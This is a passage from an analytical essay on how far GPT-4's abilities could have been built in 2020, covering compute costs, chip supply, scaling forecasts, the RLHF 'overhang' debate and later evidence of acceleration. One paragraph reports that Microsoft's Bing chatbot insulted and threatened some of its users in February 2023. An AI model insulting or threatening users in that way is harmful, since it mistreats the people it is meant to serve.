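The Chinchilla allocation is a better example of a missed opportunity. DeepMind found it using models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and a large laboratory could have run the same experiments in 2020. Researchers had little reason to try, because Kaplan and colleagues had just published a different allocation and nobody yet knew it was wrong.

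*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives more systematic evidence on what researchers could have discovered. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute that each one's inventors spent on the experiments in their paper. About half took no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which used a small fraction of the compute that GPT-3 did. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test on enough chips.

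FlashAttention, which appeared in 2022, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to develop, or 0.2% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A well-funded team in 2020 could easily have paid for those experiments.

The list is an imperfect sample of the methods that separate GPT-4 from GPT-3. It includes the Transformer and AdamW, which predate GPT-3, and DeepSeek-V3, which came out well after GPT-4. Barnett left out instruction tuning and RLHF, and could not include anything that OpenAI kept secret. He counted only the experiments that appear in each paper, so his figures omit the compute spent on failed attempts and on later checks that a method still helps in a large model. They also don't measure how hard it was to come up with the idea. An experiment that takes little compute is easy to repeat once somebody has thought of it, but in 2020 nobody had a list of the right ones to run.

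Barnett also found that the compute used to develop new methods grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. This may be partly because researchers use whatever chips they have. But if newer methods really need larger experiments, then growth in compute also creates new opportunities to improve methods, and fewer improvements were available in 2020 than it seems in hindsight.

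### What GPT-4 would have cost in 2020

OpenAI has not published the training cost of GPT-3. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated $1.65 million from the rental price of Google's AI chips, assuming the chips always ran at full advertised speed. They called this a deliberately low estimate and thought $4.6 million was probably closer, which is near Jones's $5 million. The estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4 is 11 times the $4.6 million figure. Since compute grew 65-fold, each dollar bought about six times as many operations as it had for GPT-3.

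The 65-fold increase can also be broken down by comparing the two training runs. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2021 that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in about 15 days on 10,000 V100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the A100. For GPT-4, the table uses an assumed run of 95 days on A100s at 35% of their peak speed, with the number of chips calculated from the compute estimate.

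| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (estimated) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 15 days | 95 days | 6.4 |
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 |
| Peak speed per chip (10¹² operations per second) | 125 | 312 | 2.5 |
| Share of peak speed reached | 20% | 35% | 1.8 |

The largest factor was training time, which appears to have grown from two weeks for GPT-3 to three months for GPT-4. Together with the larger number of chips, this multiplied chip time by about 15, which is nearly two thirds of the total increase in compute on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips account for about 22% and better use of them for about 14%. Spending grew a little less than chip time, by a factor of 11, because an hour on a chip had become cheaper.

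Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, the same month OpenAI presented GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have used it much earlier. Much of the A100's advantage came from doing arithmetic with fewer digits. Lohn and Musser calculated that at standard precision, an A100 gave only 5% more operations per dollar than a V100 at Google's rental prices. But training a neural network doesn't need full precision, so Nvidia's newest processors still trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017.

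At GPT-3's cost per operation, GPT-4's training run would have cost about $300 million. Google, Amazon or Microsoft could have afforded that, since Jones put their combined research and capital budgets at very roughly $100 billion a year. It would have been a much bigger risk for OpenAI, at nearly a third of the $1 billion Microsoft agreed to invest in it in 2019. The $300 million covers only the final run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

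Buying the chips might have been harder than finding the money. A 95-day run would have needed about 100,000 V100s, each running at the speed it reached in GPT-3's training. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model with 65 times the compute would have used about two thirds of a quarter's supply. Several companies trying this at once would have run out of chips.

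Lohn and Musser's estimate of supply is much higher, at about 35 million AI chips a year going into data centres. They assumed that data centres took 37% of Nvidia's chips because they provided 37% of its revenue. But a data-centre chip costs many times as much as a gaming chip, so the true number was much lower. Jones's estimate is more reliable, and Lohn and Musser acknowledge that theirs is probably too high.

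A single large company could therefore have paid for GPT-4's compute in 2020, but it would have cost about six times as much as it did later and taken up a large share of the world's supply of suitable chips.

### Forecasts of loss and forecasts of ability

The GPT-3 paper contained what a reader needed for a forecast of the loss. Brown and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

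L = 2.57 / C^0.048

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and 1.42 for 65 times as much compute. So anyone could have predicted in 2020 that the same methods with 65 times the compute would lower the loss by 18%, if the curve continued.

There was good reason to think that the trend would not continue. Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Their rule added training text so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss that amount of text could support, and they suggested that Transformers might be near their best possible performance at that point. GPT-4 took about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, 24 times the compute at which they expected the breakdown. The Chinchilla allocation removed the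 conflict by adding text much faster, but DeepMind did not publish it until 2022. In 2020, Jones could only list the expected breakdown among the possible limits and suggest that longer passages of text might help.

Branwen also admits that GPT-3's results surprised him. Based on several other large models, he had thought the scaling curves were beginning to flatten and that further growth might be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters.

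OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss is good evidence that the company knew in 2022 what loss the training run would reach, but it doesn't establish that anyone could have known this in 2020.

Predicting a model's abilities is much harder than predicting its loss. No known formula converts an 18% lower loss into an MMLU score. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, and only the largest did better than guessing. One result above chance was not enough to fit a reliable curve.

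In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts of AI test scores that he had commissioned from experienced forecasters. They expected the best MMLU score to reach about 57% by June 2022, but Chinchilla reached 67.6%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best score to rise from about 7% to 13%, but a version of PaLM that Google had tuned on scientific text scored 50%. Both results relied partly on methods that were new in 2022. The forecasters may have judged the effect of scale reasonably well but not anticipated chain-of-thought prompting or Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and training data.

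OpenAI had some success in forecasting abilities directly. It accurately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of the HumanEval programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It tracked the average logarithm of the success rate, which improves smoothly even while most attempts fail. Other abilities were hard to predict. In one test, the model had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well.

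Jones's forecast of what companies would do was wrong by a wide margin. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, 21 months after his post, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. That was the largest training run among models released before GPT-4 whose developers published enough to calculate the compute. Nine months after the post, Jones called it "shrill" and said reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed companies could afford vastly larger projects, but had found that persuading them to pay was much harder than he had thought. He had also treated his own strong reaction to GPT-3 as typical when few other people shared it.

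### Doubts about further scaling in 2021

In an online debate in late 2021, one participant mentioned reports that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned about the dangers of AI, guessed that making models larger had stopped improving the quality of their output at around GPT-3's level. He reasoned that OpenAI could easily afford a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so if it was not building one, the benefit was probably small.

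Another participant replied that Altman had also promised much more compute, so OpenAI might have found a better use for it than adding parameters. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a very different and unnerving development.

Yudkowsky's guess was wrong, since larger models kept improving and GPT-4 probably had about ten times GPT-3's parameters. But it was a natural inference from what he had heard. When a company doesn't buy something it can afford, outsiders may conclude that it has overlooked an opportunity, as Jones did about Google in 2020, or that it has looked for one and found none, as Yudkowsky did about OpenAI a year later.

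Companies also had sound reasons to wait for more evidence before spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The same compute cost about six times as much in 2020 as when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Following the 2020 allocation rule would also have wasted about three quarters of the compute at that scale, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. A dollar spent on such a run in 2020 would therefore have bought roughly a twenty-fourth as much effective compute as it did two years later. Without InstructGPT's methods, companies would also have struggled to turn the resulting model into a product.

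This defence of waiting is stronger for a 65-fold increase than for a tenfold one. A run with ten times GPT-3's compute would have cost roughly $50 million in 2020, a small sum for Google or Microsoft. It would also have supplied the missing evidence about scaling. No company is known to have tried a run of that size until Google trained PaLM. Branwen's explanation, that rivals did not believe in scaling, seems right for that period.

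Attitudes then changed quickly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Branwen recalled that many researchers had first called GPT-3 a disappointing result for so much money. Two years later, he wrote, critics were dismissing the same result as too obvious to be interesting, and DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority.

### Abilities that users had not yet seen

Christiano raised the idea of an overhang in a separate debate over whether his work on RLHF had done harm. Critics argued that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the development of dangerous ones. He answered that holding the method back would at best have created an overhang. People would have taken longer to realize what language models could do, and investment would have grown more slowly at first. Once they realized it, progress would have been faster and more abrupt.

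This overhang is unused ability in existing models, whereas Jones was writing about models that nobody had yet built. A company can close the first kind of overhang cheaply, with some tuning and a convenient website, but closing the second kind takes hundreds of millions of dollars in chips.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that its success had brought something like $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because it gave people an easy way to see progress since GPT-3 that they had not noticed. Without it, he argued, they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that ordinary training on good examples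 of conversation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Branwen had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF, though nobody in the discussion could confirm how Microsoft had trained it. If he was right, using RLHF would have made the chatbot a usable product instead of an embarrassing one, even though the two kinds of training give similar scores on standard tests.

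The dispute helps explain why the period felt like a sudden leap. OpenAI's models improved in several steps over 34 months, but most of the public first encountered them through ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and saw GPT-4 less than four months later. Public opinion was catching up with more than two years of progress. Even Branwen, who followed the field closely, had predicted in May 2022 that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. He later called this his most important mistake.

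The evidence that the abilities themselves were available in 2020 is much weaker. Tuning could bring out what GPT-3 had learned, but GPT-4's exam results came mainly from a base model that did not exist until 2022.

Christiano also conceded that some of his planned methods needed much larger models than he had expected, which counts against the premise that researchers already had the methods. He had planned to follow RLHF with more ambitious techniques, in which AI systems debate each other or break a hard question into easier ones. He expected interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3 but did not get them. He estimated that he was wrong about the necessary scale by about two orders of magnitude, and most of this follow-up work only began to succeed with models stronger than GPT-3. He considered this the best argument that his early work had made little difference, because researchers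 could have waited for better models and done it then.

### Whether progress slowed after the supposed catch-up

Compute did not grow unusually fast between 2020 and 2023, and progress did not slow afterwards. This suggests that developers were not working through a one-off backlog, which should have produced unusually fast compute growth followed by slower progress.

A 65-fold increase over 2.8 years is about 4.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's database, the compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2010, so this rate was typical. It was slower than the trend OpenAI's researchers reported in 2018, when they found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months over the previous six years, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Lohn and Musser extended that trend and projected a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days by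 the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. GPT-4 came out over a year later and used about a quarter of that compute.

They concluded that the trend could not last and that future progress would depend more on better methods and more efficient hardware. Growth did slow, as they expected, but compute still increased 65-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The sharper jump was from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which has 117 times as many parameters and came only 15 months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Branwen suggested in a later comment that GPT-3 had used up the previously unused scale that an ordinary industrial research budget could buy, and that going much further would take far more money. If there was a burst of catching up, it was probably this earlier jump.

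Progress did not slow down after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests several growth curves on four measures of ability. It fits each curve to the earlier results and checks how well the curve predicts the later ones. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's index of general capability, the length of task that models can complete, and a combined score on mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

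The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses unusual machine-learning tasks and allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three accelerating measures also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Progress in other subjects may have been steadier.

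This evidence is about what followed GPT-4. Apart from one March 2022 result for GPT-3.5, the data begin in 2023, so they can't measure the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Progress may have continued because developers kept finding new methods as compute grew, so that when the returns from one began to fall, another provided further gains. In that case, there was never a one-off backlog. The history of the three methods that were unknown in 2020 fits this explanation, as does Christiano's experience with techniques that only worked on stronger models.

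Alternatively, the backlog may have been larger than people thought, and developers were still working through it. Reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought prompting and problems with checkable answers all existed when OpenAI released GPT-4, but the first reasoning models didn't come out until 2024. Developers might have combined them sooner. Spending could also have grown further. GPT-4 cost $50 million, ten times GPT-3's $5 million, and it would have taken another twentyfold increase to reach the $1 billion that Jones thought a large company could spend.

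The second reading can explain almost any outcome, since a slowdown could be put down to the backlog running out and continued progress to some of it remaining. Testing it requires stating the size of the backlog in advance, as Jones did for money. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, spending on a single training run rose about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach Jones's figure of $1 billion about three and a half years after GPT-4, in the second half of 2026. His version of the claim therefore gives no reason to expect a slowdown in 2023 and can't support the idea that GPT-4 marked the end of a catch-up.

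No similar estimate exists for methods, because researchers can't count techniques that nobody has found yet. They can count the known ones and work out which of those an earlier team could have tested, as Barnett did.
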